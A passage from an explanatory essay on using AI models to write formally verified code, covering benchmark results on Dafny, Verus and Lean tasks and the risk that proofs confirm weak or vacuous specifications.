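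Philipp's project found such mistakes in existing tools, with soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, the solver Verus uses. Philipp used AI agents to write checkers for the answers of automated solvers, with proofs that the checkers themselves are sound. The system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker confirms the accompanying certificate, and it confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for a set of 20 Rust packages.

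### Finding the invariants without templates

The Ames methods for producing annotations don't work for code written by a language model. A language model has no schemas that an expert could annotate, and its code can take any form, so a fixed set of patterns would soon fail to match some of it. The model therefore has to produce the loop invariants itself.

In 2025, AI models succeeded only some of the time at writing code with a proof that it met its specification. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and asked nine models to write code and proofs for several thousand of them. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between attempts. Counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded, the models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved about 68,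 31 and 18 percent.

Progress since then has been very fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model had a proof success rate of 4.9 percent on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (October 2026) reports that a system using an off-the-shelf model settled all 189, each by a proof or a refutation. The same system was also tested on verification conditions, the kind of formula that the Ames group gave to its provers, and settled 597 of 600 from another benchmark.

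Results have jumped similarly on VeriContest, a collection of about a thousand competitive programming problems in Rust. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) reported that the strongest of ten models could prove only 13.82 percent of the given programs correct. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The model was not allowed to change the code or the theorems, and Lean's kernel checked every proof.

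One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps the remaining digits in `cur` and the reversed ones in `res`, so for 123 the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found the invariant that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair always leads to the correct answer. It completed the proof in about two minutes without access to the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

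The two VeriContest results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier models had one attempt in Verus, while Opus 5.5 could test proofs in Lean any number of times and submit up to 40 times. But the extra attempts probably explain only part of the improvement, because Lean accepted 71 percent of the proofs at the first submission. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus protocol on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one.

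Larger programs are still harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs, and the best one completed 27 projects. On the others, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas, and code changes in one place sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

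### Proofs of the wrong thing

The case for relying on proofs is strong where they apply, because a proof covers every possible input and nobody has to trust its author. Philipp adds that AI agents now write code faster than people can review it, but that with a machine-checked proof, people only have to review the specification.

However, a proof shows only that code meets its specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result that isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

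They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing about their results. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The method's prompt had not asked for postconditions, so these figures are mainly a reason to check what has been proved about a program described as "verified".

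I wouldn't call those proofs worthless, though.

Dafny still checks that such a program finishes and stays within its array bounds, much as the Ames safety proofs do. Such checks are misleading only if someone takes "verified" to mean "correct".

A proper specification doesn't remove the problem. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, most likely because many of the specifications were wrong or too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful results and judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated from the original.

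Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. One method is to run the specification on results known to be right or wrong and see whether it accepts only the right ones. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications this way. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't catch a specification that is too weak, because a correct program satisfies it too and no proof fails.

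This problem affects the Ames safety policies less because they are the same for every program. Staying within array bounds means the same thing in a Kalman filter as in a program for analyzing images, so experts can work out the rule once and reuse it. Because the policies are so general, they can't catch errors like the missing square root in the mixture program. A specification of the correct result could, but somebody has to write a new one for each program. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, note that writing a specification is often as hard as writing the code.

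Models can help with this step too, but in the VeriContest tests of May 2026, the strongest one produced a correct specification for only 57.16 percent of the problems. If one model writes both the specification and the program, a misreading of the request can cause the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.
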